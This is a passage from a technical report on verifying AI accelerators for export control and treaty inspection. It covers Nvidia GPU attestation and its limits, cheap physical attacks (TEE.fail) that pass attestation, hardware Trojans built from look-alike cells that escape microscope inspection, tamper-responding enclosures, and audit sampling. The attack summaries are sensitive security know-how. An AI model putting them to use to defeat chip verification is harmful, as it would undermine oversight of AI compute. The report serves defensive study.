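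Outside experts disagree about what the NSA's wording implies. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including NIST's widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while the larger P-384 may be fine for now. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred P-384, so the wording may not reflect a new attack. Hurst's caution seems right based on the wording alone, but the later confirmation of a mathematical weakness makes Valsorda's reading more likely.

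Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA has known of the weakness for a decade, partly because it dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015. The agency could also have dropped P-256 to get a larger safety margin. Constantin quotes the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who calls the discovery new, but the centre is a close partner of the NSA, so the officer is not a neutral witness.

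If Valsorda is right, laboratories have validated many modules that correctly implement a weak algorithm. More careful testing would not have found the weakness, because FIPS 140-3 does not require laboratories to assess the strength of approved algorithms.

The post-quantum replacements also carry some risk. The NSA's advice surprised Schneier because these algorithms are relatively new. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that, in the same week as the advisory, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA but offers no practical way to break them. The weaknesses described in the joint statement are separate and do not affect those two standards.

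Otto concludes from the advisory that being able to replace an algorithm matters as much as its strength. An accelerator's identity key algorithm is hard to replace when the key is fixed at the factory. If that algorithm is broken, an attacker could forge the chip's signed statements for as long as anyone still accepts them.

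## How a single chip proves its identity and firmware

When asked, an accelerator can sign a statement about itself, called an attestation report. The report concerns one physical chip at one moment, unlike a certificate. Nvidia publishes most of the steps in this process for its H100 GPU, and outside researchers have worked out many of the others.

### Confidential computing

Nvidia built attestation into the H100 mainly to support confidential computing, which stops the operator of a machine from reading a customer's data while the machine works on it. Ordinary encryption protects stored files and network traffic, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to use it, and the operator can then read it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the aim as separating the company that runs the chip from the vendor that secures it and the customer who controls the data.

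Recent Intel and AMD server processors encrypt the memory of a customer's virtual machine with a key that the operator never holds. Nvidia's confidential mode depends on such a processor, and the two chips encrypt the data that passes between them. Red Hat (2026) lists this mode as available on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, with Rubin to follow.

Confidential mode also blocks access to most of the control registers an operator could otherwise use to inspect the GPU. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) read all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in an H100's main register space. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia has not published what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't judge whether those 1,042 are harmless.

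Confidential computing mode slows some work. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an early Nvidia white paper, reports that encryption limits traffic between the processor and the GPU to about 4 gigabytes a second. That hardly matters for a long calculation on data already in the GPU's memory. Large training runs had a bigger problem because they use many GPUs. According to Nvidia's release notes, in August 2025 the company still supported only one Blackwell GPU per protected virtual machine, and its mode for eight Hopper GPUs left the links between them unencrypted. A year later, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that also encrypts the links between GPUs.

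Operators who train large models have therefore had good reasons to leave confidential mode off. Nvidia says its newer verification software can also attest some GPUs outside that mode, including through its fleet-monitoring tool. This makes attestation more useful for audits.

### From the factory to the signed report

Once the device key is in an H100's fuses, Nvidia keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key, according to Nertney. Outsiders have to take this on trust. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed file confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. The key uses a 384-bit elliptic curve, the larger of the two sizes at issue since the NSA's December 2026 advisory.

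The secure-boot chain begins at power-on. On some boards, a separate Microchip controller also checks the security processor's firmware. The GPU checks the firmware's signature to determine whether it may run. It also measures the firmware, which means it computes a hash of each part and keeps the result as a record of which firmware ran.

The GPU then combines its fused secret with some of these measurements to produce a second key pair, the attestation keys. The device key signs a certificate for the public attestation key, and the private attestation key signs reports.

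Under DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, a chip derives its signing key partly from a hash of its firmware. Altered firmware therefore gets a different key and can't sign in the name of the firmware it replaced. Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network card uses DICE. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the factory stores one of the card's certificates in protected memory, and the card generates others each time it starts.

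To begin an attestation, the verifier sends a fresh random number of at least 128 bits, called a nonce, and the GPU includes it in the report it signs. Without the nonce, an owner could record one good report, install different firmware and replay the recording to every later verifier. Nvidia's remote service also stores each nonce for 24 hours so it can reject a repeat from the same device.

The request and the reply follow SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from another industry body, DMTF, for messages between a computer and its components. SPDM has commands for fetching a device's certificates, challenging it to prove it holds its key, and requesting its measurements, so a verifier can query a GPU and a network card in much the same way.

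According to Nvidia, an H100's report is an SPDM 1.1 measurement reply. It contains 64 measurement records and a separate block that identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the board. Nvidia says the measurements include fixed hardware settings, firmware, the state of the hardware during start-up, and some settings that can change while the GPU runs.

### Checking the report

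The verifier, which is ordinary software on another machine or inside the customer's virtual machine, then works through four checks:

1. Certificates. Five certificates connect the attestation key to Nvidia's root key. The verifier gets two from the GPU and three from the driver, but it replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so that a compromised driver can't slip in a false one.
2. Revocation. The verifier asks an Nvidia service whether each certificate still stands. The possible answers are good, revoked and unknown, according to Nvidia's *API Documentation*.
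3. Signature and nonce. The verifier confirms that the attestation key signed the report and that the report contains the number it sent.
4. Reference measurements. These are the manufacturer's published fingerprints (hashes) of approved firmware and settings. The verifier downloads the signed files, called manifests, for the driver and VBIOS versions in the report and compares the fingerprints one by one.

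Nvidia's remote service returns its results as a signed token with a separate entry for each check. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists entries for the report's signature, the manifests' signatures and the certificates' status. If Nvidia has put a certificate on hold, the token includes a warning, and the customer decides whether to accept the certificate.

In full confidential mode, the GPU accepts no work until attestation software or a user marks it as ready. Because users can do this manually, a remote party that wants a failed attestation to have consequences must withhold something, such as the key that decrypts an AI model, until it sees that the GPU has passed.

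### A worked example

Suppose an accelerator reports three measurements instead of 64, with four-character fingerprints. (Nvidia's are usually written with 96 characters.) A customer accepts only firmware version 4.2. Chip A runs that version and chip B runs 4.1.

| Measured item | Reference for version 4.2 | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up firmware | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Management firmware | 03b9 | 03b9 | e5d2 |
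| Security settings | a440 | a440 | a440 |
| Result | | Pass | Fail |

Chip B fails on one line. It could be running last month's genuine release or a version with a back door. To find out which, the customer can look up the manufacturer's manifest for version 4.1. If the manifest contains e5d2, the firmware is genuine but old.

Nvidia's verifier uses the version named in the report to choose which manifest to check against. It would compare chip B with the manifest for 4.1 and pass the chip, unless Nvidia had revoked that manifest. A customer who requires 4.2 has to add a rule to check for it.

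### Matching a device to a certificate

In principle, a buyer can use the same method to check that a device runs the firmware a laboratory examined. Nvidia publishes a manifest for each product and firmware release, according to notes on the wiki of the IETF, the body that writes internet standards. The buyer would take the version from the FIPS certificate, find its manifest and check that the device's report matches. The buyer could compare the hash in a S.A.F.E. report more directly, if the reviewer hashed exactly the same data as the chip does.

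Firmware most often stops matching its certificate because the operator patches it. The patched device still passes attestation, because Nvidia publishes a manifest for the new firmware too, but the certificate lists the old version. On Hopper servers used for confidential computing, Nvidia doesn't support downgrading from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier, according to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*. If a laboratory had validated 1.7.1, an operator who had patched to 1.8.0 would have to run uncertified firmware until the next validation.

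A different board can also cause a mismatch. The identifiers of Nvidia's VBIOS manifests contain several numbers besides the version, and these appear to specify the board and the chip model. If so, two accelerators with the same GPU on different boards can need different manifests, and a certificate may cover only one of the boards.

When part of a Hopper GPU's memory fails, Nvidia can use fuses to switch off the faulty channel permanently, which changes the GPU's measurements. With drivers older than r550.127.05, a repaired GPU may fail attestation, although Nvidia stresses that this is not a security problem. An inspector unaware of these repairs might accuse an honest owner of tampering, and a dishonest owner could use a repair as an excuse for a failed attestation.

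If a FIPS certificate's boundary covers only one security block, the buyer also needs to know which of the 64 measurements belong to that block. The sample manifest in Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* labels them "Measurement_0", "Measurement_1" and so on, so the labels don't identify the block.

Nvidia could easily fix much of this by adding a column for FIPS certificates to its compatibility matrix, which already lists supported combinations of GPU, firmware, driver and confidential mode, along with the status of each manifest. Buyers would then not each have to research the certificates themselves.

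### What a pass leaves open

Nvidia describes attestation as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". Attestation can show that a system is authentic if the keys are safe, but it cannot establish that the system is unmodified or operating as intended.

Passing attestation is good evidence that a genuine key signed a fresh report, that the measured firmware and settings matched Nvidia's manifests, and that Nvidia had not revoked the certificates. The result should remain valid for a while afterward, because the hardware blocks changes to loaded firmware until the next reset. Nvidia still recommends repeating the check regularly.

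Passing attestation doesn't rule out a flawed design, altered circuitry or a copied key. The measurements cover firmware, settings and fuses but not the transistor layout. A copied key keeps working until Nvidia learns of the theft and revokes the certificate.

The word "driver" in Nvidia's manifests can mislead, because the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it but not the driver itself. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user had modified the GPU driver on the host computer and was surprised that verification still passed. Only the main processor's attestation can cover the driver, so a customer who checks the GPU alone misses a component that handles the encryption keys.

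A GPU's attestation report doesn't identify the workload, so a chip training a prohibited model and one forecasting the weather can produce identical measurements. The main processor's attestation provides more information because it measures the software that a protected virtual machine starts with. If an owner and an inspector had agreed on an exact program, the inspector could check that the machine had started it. Most owners would resist such an agreement because they change their software constantly. A general-purpose training program could also still receive forbidden data after it starts.

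The report also doesn't contain a location. Nvidia says it collects the internet address and unique identity of GPUs that use its attestation services. This could give the company a rough idea of where some chips are, but an owner can route the traffic through another country.

### Dependence on the manufacturer

Nvidia creates the device keys, signs their certificates, writes the firmware, publishes the reference measurements and runs the revocation service. Many customers also let Nvidia do the final comparison, through the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. Customers have several alternatives to that service, but all rely on data from Nvidia.

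| Option | Who compares the measurements | What still comes from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's remote service | Nvidia | Manifests, revocation answers and the verdict |
| Local verifier | The customer's own machine | Manifests and revocation answers |
| Trust Outpost | A system on the customer's premises | Manifests and revocation data, stored locally |
| Intel Trust Authority | Nvidia's remote service or, optionally, a local verifier | Manifests and revocation answers; the GPU verdict too, if Intel forwards the report |

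Nvidia labels the remote option "Most Secure" in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. That label is reasonable for a customer who trusts Nvidia and might misconfigure their own verifier. The remote service itself runs in a protected environment that supports attestation. However, the remote option is the least useful choice for a customer who wants to check Nvidia independently.

The local verifier keeps the comparison under the customer's control, and its code is open source, so anyone can see how it produces a result. Sites with no internet connection can use stored data, but a stored revocation list goes out of date, and the verifier might then accept a certificate that Nvidia has since revoked. Trust Outpost is for large or isolated sites, and customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use it, according to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

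Intel can act as a second verifier and assess the processor and the GPU together. This helps guard against a mistake or break-in at Nvidia's verification service, but offers little protection against Nvidia itself. If a government compelled Nvidia to approve firmware with a back door, Nvidia could sign a manifest for it, and the verifiers would all accept it.

Nvidia's attestation services used to be open to anyone, but Nvidia announced that from 15 August 2025 they would require an access key tied to an Nvidia account. A foreign regulator that relied on these services would therefore also depend on an American company for continued access.

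An independent check would require someone other than Nvidia to determine the expected firmware hashes. Outsiders can't compute them from source code because Nvidia keeps much of its firmware secret. A government could ask for the source code under confidentiality rules, as FIPS laboratories do, and publish its own signed list of reviewed versions. Caliptra, a root of trust, is open source, so anyone could in principle compute the expected hashes for the security block, though not for the rest of the chip. In either case, the keys would still come from the manufacturer.

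### The 2025 findings on physical access

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company announced that they had used physical access to defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that they extracted secret attestation keys from Intel machines that were fully up to date and had Intel's trusted status. An attacker with such a key can sign false statements that a remote verifier accepts. On AMD's newest processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine.

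The equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of similar equipment at around $170,000. The common defence of attestation, that such attacks need an expensive laboratory, therefore no longer holds for these processors. A company with a data centre full of accelerators could easily afford the equipment.

The findings also undermine GPU attestation. Without needing a key from an Nvidia GPU, Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation while running work with no protection, and they could present the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own. These attacks worked because the customer relies on the main processor to confirm which GPU is attached and to protect the connection to it. If the processor's statements are false, a genuine GPU report shows little about the machine that presents it.

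The work extends WireTap, an attack on older Intel servers that the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers had published shortly before. Another team had published Battering RAM, a related attack on those servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a short security notice, mentions both and repeats that such physical attacks are outside the scope of Intel's protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason. According to the researchers, Intel has indicated that it can't fix current processors with an update.

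The vendors' promises leave a gap. Nertney's white paper lists protection against "basic physical attacks" among Nvidia's goals for the H100, including attempts to read data from the connections to a server's main memory. But Nvidia relies on Intel and AMD processors to protect that memory, and neither company promises to stop someone with physical access to those connections.

The vendors' position is defensible for a bank that rents GPUs from a large cloud company, because the cloud company guards its buildings and gains little from attacking its own customers.

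An export-control official or a treaty inspector is in a much worse position, because the likely attacker owns the machine and controls the building. Some blockchain services had already relied on attestation in similar conditions. They admitted anyone with a valid attestation so that members wouldn't have to trust whoever ran the machines. The researchers broke the guarantees of several of these services.

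Chuang and colleagues suggest confirming that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only specific processors known to be in safe places. Several blockchain services have begun to do this. An inspector could also use a list of approved processors, but someone would first have to visit each site, record the processors and make sure the owner couldn't tamper with them afterwards. Enclosures that erase their keys when opened might make those visits less frequent. Without such measures, a pass from a suspect owner's machine is decent evidence that a genuine GPU answered from somewhere, but weak evidence about what that machine is running.

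## Checking manufactured chips and protecting them from tampering

Attestation does not cover a chip's circuitry, so ruling out a hardware Trojan requires checking the factory's work or the silicon itself, and making sure nobody opens the chip afterwards.

### Where a chip can change

Engineers describe an accelerator's logic in code, and design software turns the code into a layout, a file that gives the position of every transistor and wire. The layout goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry turns it into a set of masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of the chip onto a silicon wafer. Other companies may then package the finished chip with its memory and mount it on a board.

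Most chip designers don't own a factory, so files, masks and wafers change hands repeatedly. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one person with access to the layout files could be enough to tamper with a chip without the whole foundry's cooperation, because the foundry would manufacture the altered chip by its normal process.

| Step | Possible change | What standards and records can check |
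|---|---|---|
| Design tools | The software adds logic that the engineers did not write | Tool versions and access; whether the finished layout matches the original logic |
| Licensed blocks | A supplier's ready-made circuit has a hidden function | The supplier's identity and working practices; its source code, if the supplier agrees |
| Masks | Someone edits the layout before the mask maker uses it | File hashes at each handover; the masks themselves |
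| Fabrication | Someone alters the pattern or chemistry of some transistors | Staff vetting, site access, wafer records, electrical tests |
| Packaging | Someone swaps a die or adds a component | Die counts, serial numbers, X-ray images |
| Board assembly | Someone substitutes or adds a part | Parts lists, photographs, electrical tests |

A Trojan introduced through a design tool or a licensed block is already in the layout, so the finished chip matches the layout. Comparing the two can't reveal the Trojan, so someone has to review the design itself.

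Discussions of tampering at the circuit board stage focus mostly on hidden extra chips. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor complain that papers on board inspection keep citing the same few dramatic stories and rarely discuss implementation errors or security architecture. The complaint seems fair, since an attacker who finds a badly protected debugging port does not need to add a chip.

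### Accreditation and traceability

Most supply-chain schemes assess how a company works without examining its chips. ISO/IEC 20243, for example, lists practices that reduce the risk of counterfeit or maliciously altered products, such as vetting suppliers and controlling access to development systems. An assessor looks for evidence that the company follows these practices.

The US Defense Department has a stricter scheme for some of its own chips. Its Defense Microelectronics Activity accredits "trusted" suppliers separately for steps such as design, mask making, fabrication, packaging and testing, and expects them to control access and keep an unbroken record of who held the parts. Accredited foundries have mostly made older generations of chips. The scheme has not covered the Taiwanese plants that make nearly all AI accelerators, so for those chips it is more a model than a source of assurance.

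Traceability records track each chip through production. A foundry can record each die's production lot, wafer and position on the wafer, and the designer can store the same details in the chip's fuses. Packagers and board makers add serial numbers. An auditor can then check whether the number of good dies that left the foundry equals the total packaged, scrapped and in stock. Missing dies suggest theft, and surplus dies suggest counterfeits. But the records would look normal even if someone had altered the chip's circuits at an approved plant.

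Companies also lack a common way to exchange these records. NIST plans to develop standards for sharing production data along the supply chain while keeping it confidential and showing where it came from. It also plans a cybersecurity profile for chip makers. In addition, it plans to research using electron beams to check the wiring of interposers, the layers that connect several dies inside one package. This research would be especially relevant to accelerators, which rely on interposers to connect to their memory.

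### An imaging test on four chips

The best public evidence on finding Trojans in finished silicon comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. One group made ten small changes to each of four chip designs, and a second group tried to find them. The chips came from four generations of manufacturing, called 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers meaning finer circuits.

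Designers build most digital logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job. A library contains a few hundred types, and a chip may use millions of copies. The first group edited the design files instead of paying a factory to make altered chips, so the genuine chips differed from the files in 40 places out of about 3.4 million. Some edits replaced filler with a working cell, and others replaced one working cell with another.

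The second group removed silicon from the back of each chip to expose the cells and photographed them with a scanning electron microscope. Its software then compared every cell with the type named in the design file.

| Chip | Cells | Area imaged | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.1 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.8 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
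| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.1 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 1.0 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The comparison took two to five hours per chip. The 517 false alarms amount to about one per 6,600 cells, few enough for a person to check by eye. Dirt caused some of them. According to *detecting manipulations in microchips*, a summary by CASA, the German research centre involved, a single speck of dust can hide a row of cells on the 28 nm chip. Puschner expressed "cautious optimism".

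All three missed changes were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, which has the smallest features of the four. This is worrying because AI accelerators have features that are much smaller still.

The inspectors needed the design files, but only for the position, outline and type of each cell. They learned what each type should look like from other copies of it on the same chip. A chip designer could therefore give an inspector a reduced file and would not have to supply a trusted reference chip, though many designers would probably still refuse.

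### Cells that look alike

Puschner and colleagues hoped that better microscopes and software would close the gap at 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues tested this on the same images. They combined up to 50 images of each cell type to remove noise, then compared the patterns of vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots.

Five pairs of cells in the 28 nm library did different jobs but had the same via pattern. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one such pair each, and the 65 nm library had none. Most of the closest matches were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. The problem therefore lies partly in the cell libraries, and sharper pictures of the same kind may not solve it.

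The new software found every change in the original test and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. However, the first group had placed its changes at random. Dorschel and colleagues also designed, but did not manufacture, a small processor in which swapping a few cells for look-alikes removed the barrier between ordinary programs and protected memory. An inspector with images like those in the study would have missed the swaps.

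If inspectors have an independent 70% chance of finding each change, a Trojan that needs three changes has less than a 3% chance of escaping detection entirely. But an attacker who knows which cells look alike can make all three changes nearly invisible, so the real chance of missing them can be much higher.

Designers can respond by keeping the look-alike cells out of chips that need high assurance. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have very little effect on a chip's area or speed. Some more expensive forms of microscopy can show chemical differences between transistors, which might distinguish some of the look-alike pairs, but imaging a whole die this way would be slow.

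### From 28 nm to an accelerator

An H100 die is roughly 820 mm², about 850 times the area imaged on the 28 nm chip. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph it, and fifty microscopes would need a little under a month. The real times would be longer, because the H100 is several manufacturing generations beyond 28 nm and its finer circuits need greater magnification.

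The images also showed only the layer that contains the cells. An inspector would need more images to check the many wiring layers above it, and would need to inspect the stacked memory and the interposer separately.

Imaging a small root of trust looks much more realistic than imaging a whole accelerator. In the study, blocks of one or two square millimetres took a day or two each. A laboratory with the right files could plausibly do the same for a security processor, but this would not reveal a Trojan elsewhere on the die.

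No published study appears to have imaged an AI accelerator in this way. The newer result closest in feature size concerns designs that had not yet been manufactured. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with 23 designers in total tried to protect 7 nm layouts, while three experts looked for ways to add Trojans. Even the most carefully optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses, so designers can make a Trojan harder to insert but apparently cannot yet rule one out.

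Methods that leave the chip intact would be more convenient, but X-ray imaging at a useful resolution has so far required a particle accelerator, and infrared imaging is too coarse. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available defences, finds that none provides enough protection alone, and recommends combining several.

Using more than one factory reduces dependence on inspection. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest buying three security processors from different manufacturers, giving them the same instructions and acting on the majority answer. An attacker would then have to corrupt two supply chains in compatible ways. This is affordable for a small security processor but hardly for the accelerator itself.

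### Choosing which chips to destroy

Electron-microscope inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a few and must infer the condition of the rest. This inference works only if they pick the chips at random. A factory that knows which chips will be inspected can make sure those chips are flawless, and the results are then not evidence about the others.

Selecting chips at random for inspection requires some practical safeguards. The manufacturer should commit to a complete list of serial numbers before the inspector draws any, or it could leave altered chips off the list. The inspector should draw the chips after packaging, since a chip picked as a bare die could still be changed later. The inspector also has to keep the chosen chips until they reach the laboratory, so that nobody can swap them on the way.

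How many chips to destroy for inspection depends on where the change might have happened. If someone altered the masks, every chip printed with them has the same Trojan, so examining one chip closely from each mask set could reveal it. If someone swapped a few dies during packaging, a modest sample would probably contain none of them.

Checking a sample of chips also can't show whether someone copied the device keys, because each chip has its own keys and copying them leaves no mark on the silicon.

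### Seals, meshes and erased keys

A chip that leaves the factory in perfect condition may still spend years in the hands of someone with a reason to open it. Makers of hardware security modules have dealt with this problem for decades.

The simplest protection is a seal or a hard resin. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes a small module with resin covering its electronics to resist tampering and a security seal protecting its outer case. The resin would also show marks of an attack, but inspectors can't see it without opening the sealed case, so in practice they rely on the seal.

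Modules with stronger protection wrap the electronics in a mesh of fine conductors. A circuit constantly measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, and a hole or cut changes the reading. Other sensors detect radiation, laser light, and abnormal voltages and temperatures. If a sensor trips, the module erases its keys. A battery keeps the sensors running when the module is unplugged.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 study of how to build tamper protection into AI hardware, counted four devices on sale that year with the top FIPS 140 level, from IBM and Private Machines. It reports no public break of these devices, although researchers had defeated an older IBM model. The makers publish little about the defences, so outsiders can't easily judge them. Petrie and colleagues had earlier called it unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures.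 According to the 2025 study, a state probably could, and the open question is the cost per device.

Erasing keys works well for a security module, because the module is useless to a thief without them. An accelerator that loses its keys can no longer sign an attestation report, but its arithmetic units may work as well as before, so an owner who only wants unrestricted computing power would lose little. Under the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), tampering always erases the signing key and can optionally also disable the chip permanently by blowing many tiny fuses.

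Enclosures might also work without a battery. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests deriving a key from physical measurements of the enclosure. If someone damages the enclosure, the measurements change and no longer produce the key. According to *Technical Options*, producing a key this way may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds. Losing the key also stops future use only if the chip needs something that the key decrypts, such as its firmware. Even then, one leaked copy of the firmware could unlock every opened chip.

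### Getting the heat out

An Nvidia B200 produces up to 1,200 watts, and all of that heat has to cross the enclosure.

Petrie and colleagues estimated how hot a die would get inside a solid copper enclosure. The temperature difference across a layer equals the power times the thickness, divided by the conductivity times the area. For 700 watts leaving an 820 mm² die through 2 cm of copper, the difference is about 42°C. If the outside stayed at 20°C, the die would be at 62°C, which is acceptable. The estimate leaves out the thermal resistance of the joints between surfaces, which would raise the die's temperature, and the sideways spread of heat through the copper, which would lower it. A B200 uses more power but has two large dies, so the heat per square millimetre is similar.

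Copper alone does not detect tampering, and it is harder to get heat through the layer that does. Manufacturers often print tamper-sensing meshes on plastic film. By the same formula, a plastic layer a tenth of a millimetre thick would need a temperature difference of more than 400°C to carry 700 watts. The mesh therefore has to enclose the cooler as well as the chip, or the manufacturer has to replace the plastic with a material that conducts heat far better.

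If the cooler is inside the enclosure, air or liquid has to get in and out. *Technical Options* suggests air passages filled with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside could pass its heat to a second loop outside. Liquid cooling looks easier to protect, since two pipes need smaller openings than an airflow path. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks already use it.

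Radio sensing might detect tampering through the openings. A transmitter inside the case measures how signals bounce, and a foreign object changes the pattern. The enclosure proposals cite a prototype that had been tested only with metal probes. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) notes that a determined attacker might learn to imitate the normal pattern, and that signals may not reach every corner of an existing computer.

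### Repairs, false alarms and cost

Accelerators fail often enough that the size of the enclosure matters. If one in twenty failed each year, a sealed tray of eight would have about a two-in-three chance of getting through a year without a failure, and a sealed rack of 72 would have about a one-in-forty chance. With one accelerator per enclosure, technicians can replace a faulty unit much as they do now.

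Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. Their makers could include spare accelerators so that broken ones can be left in place. According to *Technical Options*, this would probably work better in systems where the GPUs connect through central switches than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed device disrupts the routes between its neighbours. But a large enclosure is a more attractive target, because an attacker who defeats it gets every chip inside.

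Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for an enclosure around an accelerator. Petrie and colleagues list a tolerable rate as a design goal and say it needs thorough testing. Accelerators heat up and cool down as their workload changes, which may disturb sensors calibrated for cooler devices.

Even a low rate of false alarms would be noticeable in a large fleet. With one false alarm per thousand enclosures a year, an owner of 100,000 accelerators would have about two a week. If each one destroyed a chip, the owner would lose 0.1% of the fleet annually, which is affordable. The confusion could be worse than the expense, because an inspector would have to work out which of the hundred dead chips had not been tampered with. An enemy who learned to trigger the tamper response remotely could also disable a whole data centre.

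Batteries cause a similar problem. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, losing battery power triggers the tamper response, so a spare accelerator left too long in a warehouse might destroy itself. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* suggests supplying power during shipment, as is done for refrigerated goods.

Petrie and colleagues see no major reason for enclosures to be expensive to manufacture, but they had no finished design to price. Data that leaves the enclosure also needs encryption. They estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's direct links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power if it had no dedicated encryption circuits.

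### Prototypes and tests so far

The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes of the whole system by the end of 2025. At the time, Petrie and colleagues were building a demonstration from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. No test results for a complete tamper-responding enclosure on a data-centre accelerator appear to be public. A start-up called TamperSec is developing such an enclosure, according to a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong. The advertisement promises protection against even nanometre-scale changes to a chip but gives no measurements.

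The only physical test on an AI accelerator covered just the last step, destroying the chip. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reports eight trials with small explosive charges on Nvidia's P100, an older data-centre GPU. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The speaker considers the method ready for immediate use, but these results make that hard to accept. Data centres would also need permits and trained staff, and the trials did not include a sensor to detect tampering.

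Simpler protection may be enough where guards and inspectors can reach the machines. *Technical Options* suggests adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material. Some older seals can be broken, but an attacker would struggle to break thousands in one data centre unnoticed. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes enclosures, sensors and unannounced hardware inspections inside a guarded site, mainly to stop machines from secretly sending data out. It estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the computing cluster, based on three weeks of research and no trial. The approach avoids the hardest engineering problem, which is making each enclosure withstand an expert attacker who has unlimited time alone with it.

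## Audits of data centres and exported chips

Data centres that house AI accelerators already go through regular audits. Most of these audits assess how well the operator protects customers' data and don't require the auditor to count chips. Export-control officials need to know how many chips there are and where they are.

### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and FedRAMP

Business customers often ask a cloud company for a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company first describes its controls, which are routines such as cancelling a former employee's access within a day. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether staff followed them over a period, usually three months to a year. The auditor lists any failures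 and gives an opinion, which can be favourable despite a few failures.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation lists its risks, decides which of the standard's 93 reference controls apply, and gives reasons for leaving out the rest. A certification body then audits the organisation and issues a certificate valid for three years, with a smaller audit each year in between. The organisation sets the scope, so a certificate might cover its head office and only one of its ten data centres.

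FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies, gives the company less discretion. Its controls come from a NIST catalogue, and a service that handles moderately sensitive data must meet 323 of them. An independent assessor tests the controls before approval and retests a selection each year.

All three rely heavily on samples. Suppose a company changed its servers' firmware 3,000 times in a year and requires a second person to approve each change. An auditor might pick 25 changes and ask to see the approvals. If staff skipped the approval one time in ten, a random sample of 25 would include at least one unapproved change 93% of the time. If they skipped it one time in a hundred, this would happen only 22% of the time. A sample of this size is therefore likely to reveal a careless habit, but it would probably miss a single deliberate act.

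### What an auditor sees of the hardware

An auditor who visits a data centre looks at locks, cameras and badge readers, and may compare the visitor log with the list of people who had permission to enter. The auditor may also pick a few machines from the inventory and ask to see them, mainly to confirm that the company keeps its inventory up to date. Auditors do not normally open servers or request signed attestations from GPUs.

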